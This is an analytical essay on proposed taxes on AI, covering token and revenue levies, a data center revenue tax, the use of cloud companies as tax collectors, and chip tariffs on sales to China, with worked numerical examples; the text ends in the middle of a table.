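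The token charge may be more useful for taxing free AI. At the starting rates, it exceeds the sales charge only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI sales. A developer with $1 billion in AI sales would face a sales charge of $30 million. If it also gave away as many tokens as it sold, its tokens would be worth $2 billion and it would owe $40 million. The token charge reaches free AI only if it covers all tokens processed, as PRIA describes it. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers instead to the tokens that companies sell, which would leave out free ones.

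Unlike Cuban's plan, the bill would make a company pay the tax itself if it uses an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs. That closes an obvious gap, but officials would have to prove why the company adopted the model, and few employers would admit that they did it to cut jobs.

Linking the rate to unemployment has a similar weakness, because the unemployment rate doesn't show why people are out of work. Official US unemployment rose above 14 percent in April 2020 because of the pandemic. Under Casar's formula, a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax, just as companies were trying to cut costs. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax, but only in extraordinary national emergencies.

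The starting rates would also pay for few jobs. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to $68 billion a year, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion. If a job with health insurance costs $75,000 a year, that would pay for about 27,000 jobs. A million such jobs would cost $75 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue at that pace. Other developers would pay too, but a program on that scale would need much higher rates or a much larger industry.

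Two other Democratic senators have worked on similar ideas. In September, Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would tax AI and digital advertising to fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), Brian Schatz planned a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on the revenue of AI companies. Companies could not subtract this tax from their taxable income, whereas oil producers could subtract the US windfall tax of the 1980s from theirs.

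### Wyden's tax on data center revenue

In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden released the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which would tax data centers instead of AI services. It calls for a "low single-digit" tax on the revenue of data center operators in the United States. The tax would cover training as well as serving customers.

A company that uses its own data centers has no revenue from them, which Faivre and Cen identified as a way to avoid taxes on data center computing. Wyden's staff would prevent this by calculating a minimum revenue from the data center's costs. Officials would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's rent, wages and electricity, then add a typical profit for the technology industry. The operator would owe tax on that figure or on its actual revenue, whichever was higher.

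Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data center for its own chatbot. Officials count a tenth of the cost each year, or $100 million, and running the center costs another $60 million a year. They add 15 percent for profit, which brings the minimum revenue to $184 million. A 3 percent tax on that amount would collect about $5.5 million a year.

The staff suggest applying this minimum to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets, and to any data center that provides more than half of its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. The tax would exempt internet infrastructure, the small IT departments of ordinary businesses, and small local operators that don't sell to one of the large cloud companies. Only the largest operators would owe tax on assets dating from before 2024.

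The proposal covers data centers in space but leaves open what to do about foreign data centers that serve American customers. Wyden's staff think America's technical lead and other barriers may keep companies from moving. The tax would do little for countries that have AI users but no data centers. If a data center in Virginia processed requests from users in Kenya, the United States would collect the tax.

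### When the tax is larger than the profit

Enache's figures for digital services taxes follow from dividing the tax rate by the profit margin, which gives the share of profit that a revenue tax takes. The table shows the share a 3 percent tax would take if the company could not raise its prices.

| Profit margin | Share of profit that the tax takes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 30% |
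| 3% | 100% |
| 2% | 150% |

*Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel, 2026) applies a 3 percent tax on revenue to a data center modeled by the Tax Foundation. The data center has $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit, a margin of 15 percent. In Charlotte, North Carolina, it pays 24 percent of its profit in existing federal, state and local taxes. In Santa Clara County, California, it pays 80 percent, mostly because of taxes on property and electricity. The revenue tax adds $6.6 million, which raises these figures to 44 and 100 percent. If the margin were 10 percent, total taxes would exceed profit in four of the 12 places in the model.

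Michel, who works at the Cato Institute, assumes that the operator bears the full cost. If demand for data centers is as strong as Wyden's staff believe, operators could pass much of the tax on to customers. They might also deduct it from their taxable income, which would reduce the total in Santa Clara to about 96 percent. Michel's point about fairness is harder to answer. Wyden's staff want the tax to fall mainly on the largest companies, but if those are also the most profitable, they would lose a smaller share of their profits to it than their weaker competitors would.

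A revenue tax adds to the loss of a company that is losing money. A 3 percent tax on all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost $510 million and nearly doubled its operating loss of $567 million.

### Tax on top of tax

A revenue tax can also fall on the same computing several times. Suppose a cloud company sells $60 of computing to a developer. The developer uses it to provide $100 of AI services to a software company, which sells a finished product to a consumer for $150. The table compares a 3 percent tax on every sale with a 3 percent VAT, which lets each business subtract the tax its suppliers have paid.

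| Seller | Price | Revenue tax | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $60 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Developer | $100 | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Software company | $150 | $4.50 | $1.50 |
| Total | | $9.30 | $4.50 |

The revenue tax comes to 6.2 percent of the final price, more than twice the official rate. A company that did all this work itself would make only one sale and owe $4.50, so the tax gives companies a reason to merge. It would favor a group like Google, which has its own data centers, models and consumer products, over a small software company that has to buy its AI from another company.

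Casar's and Wyden's taxes would each apply to only some sales in the economy, but one would add to the other if both became law, because Wyden's would tax the computing a developer rents and Casar's would tax the services the developer sells.

Albrecht compares a compute tax to a tariff on imported car parts, and says a 10 percent tariff on the parts can become 30 percent on the finished car. That exaggerates the effect of a tax that applies only once. If computing makes up a fifth of a product's cost, a 10 percent tax on computing adds about 2 percent to the total.

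### Taxing only the final buyer

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend taxing AI only when someone buys it for their own use. Irwin and colleagues base much of their proposal on this work, a 2025 paper on how governments could raise money as AI replaces labor. In the paper's model, the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of the economy, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, labor taxes can raise at most 46 percent of the economy's output. If capital's share rises to 90 percent, the maximum falls below 10 percent.

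Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing in two stages. As long as people remain the main consumers, governments should rely more on taxing consumption. If AI systems eventually produce most output and consume much of it, governments should tax AI capital directly.

They oppose taxing the computing that businesses use to make other things, comparing it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution" in a passage that Reason Foundation quotes in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*. The argument draws on a result by economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that governments should generally avoid taxes that push businesses into less efficient production methods.

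Suppose a law firm can have a contract translated by AI for $95 or by a person for $100. A 10 percent tax on AI raises its price to $104.50, so the firm hires the person. The translation now costs $5 more, and the AI tax raises nothing. If the government instead taxes the bill that the firm sends to its client, the tax is the same for either method, so the firm chooses the cheaper one.

Albrecht points out that a token tax that exempts business purchases is just an ordinary sales tax or VAT on AI services for consumers. Most countries already have such a tax. Germany, for example, charges 19 percent VAT on a private chatbot subscription. It also collects VAT when consumers buy taxable products from businesses that use AI. A special consumer tax on AI would add little, since many developers, including Anthropic, sell mostly to businesses.

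Irwin and colleagues also present the token tax as a way to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers. The exemption conflicts with this aim because employers who replace workers with AI are business customers and would pay nothing extra. Casar's tax covers business use, so it could slow the replacement of workers, but it would also create the inefficiency that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid.

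### Does the tax system already favor AI?

The translation example leaves out payroll taxes, and supporters of a token tax think this changes the answer. OnLabor, which describes the price of a token as the "wage paid for machine labor", reports that Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater argue that employers pay payroll tax on their workers but can deduct what they spend on AI. Wages are deductible too, so the main difference is the payroll tax.

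US employers and employees together pay 15.3 percent of most wages in payroll tax, or about $14 of the $100 that the human translator costs. Without the tax, the translator would cost $86, less than the AI. On these numbers, the firm chooses AI only because of the tax system, and a 10 percent tax on AI would correct the mistake. The true bias is smaller than $14 because part of the payroll tax pays for the worker's future pension.

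This is a good reply to the claim that any tax on AI in business is wasteful, but it supports lower payroll taxes at least as well as a new tax on AI. Albrecht cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on the bias against labor and would fix that bias before taxing machines. A token tax also falls on AI that helps workers do their jobs, where no worker is replaced and no payroll tax is lost. But if Congress cut payroll taxes, it would have to replace the lost revenue.

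Casar gave a different answer to the efficiency argument in his interview. He said that revenue from a tax on AI would grow as companies used more AI, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. That helps if the tax is meant to fund jobs for displaced workers, but it doesn't show that the tax is efficient.

Ostertag, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, doubts that governments will need the money. Labor's share of income has fallen by only about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. The foundation calculates that tax revenue would not fall unless that share, now about 57 percent, dropped by 5 percentage points in a single year. She also thinks mass unemployment is very unlikely, because at most about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation.

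The historical trend is weak evidence about machines that can do most office work, since companies had no such machines for nearly all of those 73 years. The 5-point test also misses a slower decline. If labor's share fell by 2 points a year for ten years, tax revenue might never drop in any one year, yet it could become far too small relative to the economy and the number of people who needed help. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but wages stagnated. They suggest delaying the tax until AI brings exceptional growth or profits, so that the tax doesn't slow adoption too early.

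Both sides may overstate what a low rate would do. A 3 percent tax can hardly save many jobs or do much harm to productivity when model prices are falling much faster than that. Albrecht notes that the economic waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a 3 percent tax causes roughly a hundredth of the waste of a 30 percent tax. His objection is much stronger against the very high rates needed to pay everyone a basic income from AI use alone. Korinek expects a compute tax to raise only "a little bit of money".

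For a country with many users and no large developer, where a tax is collected may matter more than these losses. Irwin and colleagues favor taxing tokens where the customer is because such a country could then tax foreign companies wherever they put their data centers. But a German tax aimed at the sales of large AI companies would fall mostly on American ones, and the US government would probably treat it like a digital services tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together to make retaliation harder. Raising VAT would be easier to defend because German companies would pay it too, but German customers would probably bear most of the cost.

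## Cloud companies as tax collectors

To find out how much a company owes, tax offices rely mostly on third-party reporting and withholding rather than inspection. In third-party reporting, someone other than the taxpayer tells the tax office about a payment. In withholding, the payer deducts the tax before handing over the money. Employers usually do both with wages. Irwin and colleagues, who proposed the token tax, want cloud companies to do something similar for AI.

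### Why tax offices need so few inspectors

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees and only they report their pay. Tax officials would have reason to doubt all 10,000 returns. If the employer also reports the wages, a computer can flag the returns that don't match. The employer has little reason to understate wages, because it deducts them from its own taxable profit.

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how third-party reporting affects tax evasion in an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The audits showed that people had failed to declare well under 1 percent of the income that someone else had reported, but around 40 percent of the income that only they could report. Total evasion was low because third parties reported most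 Danish income.

The following year, the tax office sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

When a developer counts its own tokens, the tax office has only the developer's word for the total, as it does with a self-employed plumber's income. The cloud company is the closest equivalent to an employer that reports its workers' wages, because it owns the machines that run the model and knows how long they ran.

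### The three-stage token audit

Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running a developer's model collect the count of billed tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government. Cloud companies already record how much computing each client uses and whether it goes to training or to answering requests. The law would have to require them to collect token data as well.

The cloud company first checks the developer's token count without seeing how the model produced its answers. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 chips for a day, and each chip can produce up to 1,000 tokens a second, for a maximum of 86.4 billion tokens. If the developer reports 20 billion, it may be hiding most of its sales, or the chips may have been idle for much of the day. The developer may also have run a larger model that produces only 250 tokens a second per chip, in which case the maximum is 21.6 billion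 and the report is believable.

A dishonest developer could distort such a check in several ways. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so the developer could report the lowest count. It could secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it names. It could also leave out the model's reasoning, which an auditor cannot see in the answer.

If the outside check fails, the cloud company would charge the developer for a standard number of tokens per answer, depending on the type of model and the language. An independent commission would update the standards. Irwin and colleagues take this idea from Norway, where a public board sets "norm prices" for crude oil and oil companies pay tax as if they had sold at those prices. A company therefore can't lower its Norwegian tax by selling oil cheaply to its own refinery abroad.

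The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks because Norway measures the quantity of oil and estimates only the price, which it can base on a world market. Developers publish their token prices, but the quantity is uncertain, and no market can show how many tokens an average answer takes. A standard also benefits developers whose models use more tokens than the average. If the standard is 1,500 tokens per answer and a developer's model uses 3,000, the developer can halve a per-token tax by making the outside check fail, so that the standard applies.

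As a last resort, the developer has to show outside auditors how its model generates answers. This should settle the count, but Irwin and colleagues expect it to be hard to legislate because developers want to protect trade secrets. They also say the outside check and the standard rates are both unsolved problems, so for now an audit would need the inspection they meant as a last resort. That greatly weakens their claim that a token tax is easier to enforce than other taxes on automation. Irwin's summary of an October 2026 INET Oxford talk, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, still describes many technical, economic and legal questions as unanswered.

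### Checking the money instead

Much of this procedure may be unnecessary. The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage of the customer's bill, so officials need to know how much the developer charged, not how many tokens it processed. The token count matters for a fixed charge per token, and for AI that a company gives away or sells as part of something else.

Value-added tax already gives officials a way to check what companies charge each other. A business needs invoices from its suppliers to claim back the VAT on its purchases. Suppose a German company buys €1 million of AI services from a German supplier at the standard rate of 19 percent. The buyer claims back €190,000. If the supplier declares only €600,000 of sales and €114,000 of VAT, officials who compare the buyer's invoices with the supplier's return will find €76,000 missing. The buyer won't help hide the sale, because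 it would lose its refund.

The same method could expose false token counts. Irwin and colleagues point out that a developer gains by reporting too many tokens to its customers and too few to the tax office. If the tax office collects the customers' bills, it can compare the two counts, so a developer that does both risks being caught.

Invoice matching doesn't stop fraudsters from setting up companies that charge VAT, issue invoices and disappear before paying the government. It also fails with consumers, who claim nothing back and have no reason to keep an invoice. This is a problem for the proposal by Irwin and colleagues, which would exempt business customers and tax only final sales.

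Banks and card companies can fill part of that gap. Since 2024, the European Union has required payment companies to report anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments from EU customers in a quarter. A foreign developer selling chatbot subscriptions to German households would easily exceed that threshold. Argentina makes local card issuers collect VAT on many foreign digital services when they bill the cardholder. For sales to consumers, card companies seem better collectors than cloud companies because they handle the payment and know where the card was issued.

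### Chicago's tax on rented computing

Chicago requires computing companies to collect a tax from their customers. The city's lease tax has covered rented computer time since 1974, according to the Chicago Department of Finance's *Nonpossessory Computer Leases* (2015). It applies when a customer in Chicago uses a provider's computer or software, even if the computer is outside the city. A city ruling lists word processing, spreadsheets, tax preparation and searches of legal databases among the taxable uses. A paid subscription to an AI chatbot seems to be taxable too, but free use is not, because the city taxes only payments.

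The customer owes Chicago's tax, and the provider must collect it. If the provider has too little connection with Chicago for the city to require it to collect, the customer has to pay the city directly. Providers generally determine a customer's location by their home or main business address, which they can take from a credit card's billing address or a ZIP code.

For a business with several offices, the tax covers only the part of the bill for use in Chicago. The city presumes that each person uses the software at their main office. If a company pays $1 million for 400 users and 100 of them work in Chicago, it owes 15 percent of $250,000, or $37,500. This rule would be hard to apply to AI agents that run without a person at a desk. A company could attribute them to an office in another city, and Chicago would have to show that this was unreasonable.

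The rate on cloud services has almost tripled in ten years.

| From January | Rate on cloud services |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.25% |
| 2020 | 7.25% |
| 2021 | 9% |
| 2025 | 11% |
| 2026 | 15% |
| 2027 (proposed) | 20% |

The accounting firm ORBA lists the 2020 and 2021 increases in Chicago's lease tax, and EY (2026) confirms the 2026 increase. The city's 2026 budget estimated that the tax would raise $1.2 billion, according to *2027 City of Chicago Budget Proposal Overview* (Cubbage, 2026). That is roughly what Britain's digital services tax raises nationwide, although Chicago's rate is far higher and its tax also covers rented goods such as cars and tools. BGA Policy's *2026 preliminary budget overview* (2025) attributes $334 million of expected new revenue in 2026 to higher cloud taxes.

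At a rate of 20 percent, the city expects to collect $1.6 billion in 2027. Its revenue estimates have kept rising along with the rate, which suggests that most customers have stayed. This is weak evidence, however, because the estimates are forecasts and businesses everywhere were buying more cloud services.

The proposed increase has also prompted an argument about who pays the tax. The mayor's office says that large corporations generate 77 percent of the revenue and names Google and Amazon among the biggest payers. Gorcyca (2026) replies in *Mayor Wants to Raise Chicago's Rental Tax to 20%* that renters owe the tax and the companies only collect it. Both can be right, because Google and Amazon may send the city much of the money while their customers bear most of the cost. The city benefits from being able to collect from a few large companies with reliable billing records.

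In November, a majority of Chicago's aldermen said they would not support the increase. Later that month, CBS News' *Mayor Johnson revises 2027 Chicago budget plan* (2026) reported that the mayor's revised budget was still unlikely to win a majority.

Courts limit how freely Chicago can decide where a customer is. A city tax ruling had told car rental offices just outside Chicago to presume that customers who lived in the city would drive there. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this presumption in *Hertz Corp. v. City of Chicago* (2017), and the City of Chicago's *Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax (7550)* now lists the city's ruling as invalid. A billing address is a similar shortcut, though it is probably a better guide to where someone uses software than to where someone drives a rented car.

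Chicago's method could work on a larger scale. Ramzanali lists a cloud computing tax as an option for cities, states and the federal government, but notes that some cities would need their state's permission.

### Value-added tax from sellers abroad

The European Union collects VAT on digital services from companies that have no office there. The tax depends on where the consumer lives. A foreign seller can register in one member country, file a single return each quarter and send all the money to that country's tax office, which passes it on to the others.

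Suppose an American developer with no European office registers in Ireland and sells €10 million of subscriptions to consumers in Germany and €5 million in France. German VAT is 19 percent and French VAT is 20 percent, so the developer sends Ireland €2.9 million. Ireland passes €1.9 million to Germany and €1 million to France.

The seller normally needs two matching pieces of evidence of the customer's location, such as a billing address, the country of the bank or an internet address. When a consumer buys through an app store, European law usually treats the store as the seller, so the store owes the VAT. Large technology companies therefore already collect tax on the sales of thousands of small software companies. Business customers instead calculate the VAT on foreign services themselves and enter it on their own returns.

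This system lets one country's tax office collect for all the others, but only because the members share a body of law and have agreed to divide the money. It also depends on foreign sellers choosing to register. A large developer has reason to register because it has a European business to protect, but a small one with no assets in Europe could ignore the rules for years.

### When the cloud company owns part of the developer

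Third-party reporting of wages works because the employer and the worker have different interests, but a cloud company and an AI developer may not. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models in its own data centers, so it would be reporting on itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a combined company, but its reports still would not be independent.

Partial ownership weakens the arrangement too. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Suppose a cloud company owns a fraction s of a developer and helps it hide some tax. If officials have a chance p of finding out, and the cloud company then has to pay the whole tax plus a fine equal to a fraction f of it, hiding the tax is profitable for the cloud company on average when

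p < s / (1 + f).

| Cloud company's stake in the developer | Hiding tax pays below this chance of detection, with no fine | With a 75% fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 10% | 10% | 6% |
| 25% | 25% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 57% |

If the law makes cloud companies liable for the entire tax, one with a small stake in the developer would need to be fairly sure of escaping detection before it chose not to report. Without that liability, it would have much less to lose. The calculation leaves out the developer's value as a customer. A supplier may hesitate to report a customer as large as OpenAI is for Microsoft, even if it owns none of the customer's shares.

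Large companies find it hard to keep false records secret because many employees see them. Occasional government audits and a reward for staff who report fraud would make it riskier for a cloud company and its AI customer to cheat together. But the audits would need inspectors who understand AI, and using cloud companies as tax collectors was supposed to save the government from hiring many of them.

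### Users abroad and private data

Cloud companies know where their machines are but often don't know who is using them. When the student in Munich asks her study assistant a question, the Dublin software company may send it to Anthropic, which may process it on a rented machine in Virginia. The owner of that machine might see that the request came from Anthropic but not that it began in Munich. The Dublin company has the student's billing address, so it is much better placed to collect a German tax.

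A cloud company could collect the German tax only if the developer told it where each user was, so the tax would again depend on self-reporting. Germany could order the cloud company's German subsidiary to help, and could seize the subsidiary's assets if it refused. A country with no large data center would have fewer assets to seize. For such a country, a levy should depend on where the user is, as Irwin and colleagues argue, but the cloud company is often the wrong business to collect it.

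Collecting more data would also create confidentiality problems. A cloud company can count tokens without reading the text, but detailed records could show it how many customers a developer has and when they use the developer's models. Google could learn a great deal about Anthropic this way, since it is both a supplier and a competitor. A tax law could let cloud companies report only monthly totals and forbid them to use the data for anything else, although even the totals would be useful to a rival.

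Irwin and colleagues suggest research on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that protect data even from the machine's owner. Such an area could count tokens and issue a signed total without revealing the text. Researchers would still have to show that the method works on a large scale without slowing the models too much.

A foreign government's request may also conflict with local law. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a foreign court or agency's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. Anonymous totals would mostly avoid this problem, but an auditor who wanted to check the totals against individual customers would still face it.

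### Models on a company's own machines

A company can avoid both the developer and the cloud company by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their audit. However, many companies run open-weight models on rented machines, so downloading a model does not always hide its use.

| How a company uses AI | Who else has a record of it |
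|---|---|
| A closed model over the internet | The developer, its cloud company and the customer's bank |
| An open-weight model on rented machines | The cloud company, which knows the machine time and the rent |
| An open-weight model on its own machines | Nobody, apart from those who sold it the chips and the electricity |

A levy on tokens that developers sell would miss companies that run open-weight models themselves, whether on rented machines or their own. A tax on rented computing, like Chicago's, would cover those that rent. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to reach those that own their machines, which would move the point of collection from the cloud to the hardware.

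The share of the tax base that would leave depends partly on how good downloadable models are. In December 2026, the best of them were about three to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on the measure. A company satisfied with what closed models could do that spring could therefore soon get much the same from a model on its own machines. It keeps paying a developer mostly because of cost and convenience, since running its own model would mean buying chips, hiring engineers and keeping the machines busy.

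A simple example can illustrate how the levy's rate matters. Suppose customers spend $100 on closed models before the levy. Those who could switch to an open-weight model would pay between 0 and 50 percent more to run it themselves, with customers spread evenly across that range, and each switches when the levy exceeds that extra cost. In one case, half of the spending comes from customers who can't switch because they need the newest closed models, and in the other, all customers can switch.

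| Levy | Revenue if half of the spending can leave | Revenue if all of it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.91 | $2.82 |
| 10% | $9.00 | $8.00 |
| 20% | $16.00 | $12.00 |
| 40% | $24.00 | $8.00 |

Casar's charge on AI sales starts at 3 percent, and at that rate the government would lose little even if every customer could switch. A 40 percent levy would lose four-fifths of its base in that case. These loss figures are invented, and nobody knows how the real costs of switching are distributed, but they suggest that a narrow gap between open and closed models would threaten a high levy much more than a low one. Companies that already run their own models are outside the base whatever the rate.

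### What a cloud company should not decide

A cloud company can record machine time, deduct a fixed percentage from a payment, send the money to the government and report any figures that don't match. In the plan that Irwin and colleagues describe, it would also decide whether a developer's count was believable and when to use a standard rate instead. Those decisions, which tax officials call assessment, determine how much the developer owes. Leaving assessment to a private company is much harder to justify, particularly if the company sells rival models.

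Courts have long objected to judges with a financial interest in the result. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case earned extra money from court costs only when he convicted a defendant. A developer could make a similar objection if Google had set its tax bill. The developer would need a tax office that could correct the bill and an independent court to hear an appeal. Prosecutors would also have to decide whether an incorrect count was fraud or a mistake.

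In Chicago, cloud providers charge the tax and hold the money in trust for the city. The Department of Finance interprets the law and can waive penalties for companies that come forward voluntarily. The comptroller can settle disputes with the approval of the city's lawyers. Courts can overrule the city, as they did in *Hertz*.

Cloud companies can switch off a developer's machines within minutes, a means of enforcement that tax offices lack. Officials may need years to seize a developer's assets. But a cloud company that could cut off developers on its own authority could shut down a competitor over a disputed tax bill. The law should therefore require a court order before a cloud company cuts off a developer for unpaid tax.

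## Chips and data centers as points of collection

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines pays neither a developer nor a cloud company, but it must still buy chips and electricity. Governments could collect a levy on those purchases. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through a chokepoint, a stage of supply that few firms control, and data centers stay where their owners build them. In 2026 the United States began charging 25 percent on some AI chips bound for China, the closest any government has come to a chip levy.

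### A few suppliers and their governments

To make an AI chip, a factory prints a design onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. The shares in the table are rough.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Governments with legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% | The Netherlands and the EU; the United States, through American parts |
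| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) | About 90% | Taiwan; the United States, through American tools and TSMC's factories in Arizona |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nearly 100% together | South Korea and the United States |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | 60% to 85%, depending on the measure | The United States |

Nvidia's share of chip spending is higher than its share of computing power. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centers, and they don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on those chips.

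Governments can stop a chip sale more easily than they can tax it. American export rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools, so the US government can forbid TSMC from supplying a Chinese company. But it cannot charge customs duty on a chip that goes directly from Taiwan to Japan. The Netherlands could not put its own export duty on ASML's chipmaking machines either, because the EU sets its members' trade policy with the rest of the world.

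The stage at which a government collects also affects how much it raises. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent for the quarter to October 2026, so making its products cost about 25 cents per dollar of sales. A 10 percent levy on Nvidia's sales would raise about four times as much as a 10 percent levy on those costs. However, a levy on Nvidia's sales would miss the chips that Google designs and uses itself, while a levy on TSMC's sales would cover both companies' chips.

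### Fifteen percent without a law

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly because the Chinese military could use them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 but reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips they sold to China.

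Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, later said that he had refused to make the payment. He testified under oath on December 2, 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) quotes him as saying "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" to require the payment. His testimony shows that a demand for payment is weak when no law requires the company to pay, even when the president makes the demand and the company needs his permission to sell. It doesn't settle whether Nvidia ever paid anything.

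The US Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor. By that reasoning, 15 percent of a chip's price would be hard to justify as a fee for processing a license. A 2018 export control law also forbids the government from charging for license applications.

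### A detour through American customs

The next deal covered the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump had asked for 50 percent of the proceeds and that he himself had suggested 15 and accepted 25. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports that Huang would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share of newer chips.

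This time the administration used a tariff. In a letter on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal describe how it works. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to send them to the United States for a security review. Customs charges 25 percent when they arrive. The Commerce Department then grants an export license, and the chips go on to China. Unlike the ships that paid Denmark's toll, the chips pass through the collection point only because the government requires it.

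The tariff's legal basis is Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. That section lets the president charge duties after the Commerce Department investigates how imports affect national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and these chips are imports when they arrive in the country.

Wyden and Neal call the arrangement an unconstitutional export tax. They argue that Congress wrote Section 232 to deal with dangerous imports, whereas this tariff helps send powerful chips to China. In practice, the tariff works like an export tax. The United States normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer re-exports unused, and this tariff would raise almost nothing if that rule applied.

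The detour may have created the constitutional problem, because chips that pass through the United States become American exports. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state, so Congress could probably tax Nvidia's sale of it. But that would take a new law, whereas the president already had the power to set tariffs.

The objection seems strong, but someone has to raise it in court. The importer would normally do that, and Nvidia would risk its export licenses by suing. A court could also leave the government a simpler option, an ordinary tax on an exporter's net income, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918).

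### How China responded and how much money arrived

Companies asked for permission to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But the approved chips were listed as "Approved, not shipped" in the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

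In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing had been blocking imports while Chinese companies built up their own chip industry. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take the first deliveries, deciding case by case. The US had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong, where those chips were supposed to go, lacks the electricity to run them.

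The best public figure is $955 million in tariffs assessed on this class of chips through early November, which Taylor (2026) found in customs statistics and reported in *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*. At a 25 percent rate, that implies about $3.8 billion of taxed imports. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October and almost none before that, so its share of the tariffs should be at least $600 million. Taylor, a former official and a fierce critic of Trump, puts it at up to $820 million. Assessed duties can differ from what the government finally collects, and Taylor found no public account of that amount or of where the money went.

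Even $955 million is a small sum for this industry. Nvidia's data center business took in $107.6 billion in the October quarter, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of that. For the next quarter, Nvidia expected total revenue of about $130 billion and assumed no data center computing sales in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

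The approvals could have brought in much more. They covered nearly 580,000 H200s, which at an assumed price of $30,000 each would sell for $17.4 billion and generate about $4.4 billion in tariffs. That revenue depends on China as much as the United States, because the tariff raises nothing if China refuses the chips.

### What a levy on all AI chips could raise

If buyers don't react, a chip levy raises

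rate × annual sales × (1 − untaxed share).

At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia's data center sales come to about $430 billion a year. This figure includes some networking equipment and excludes sales by other chip designers, but it is a reasonable starting point.

| Rate | Nothing untaxed | 10% untaxed | 98% untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
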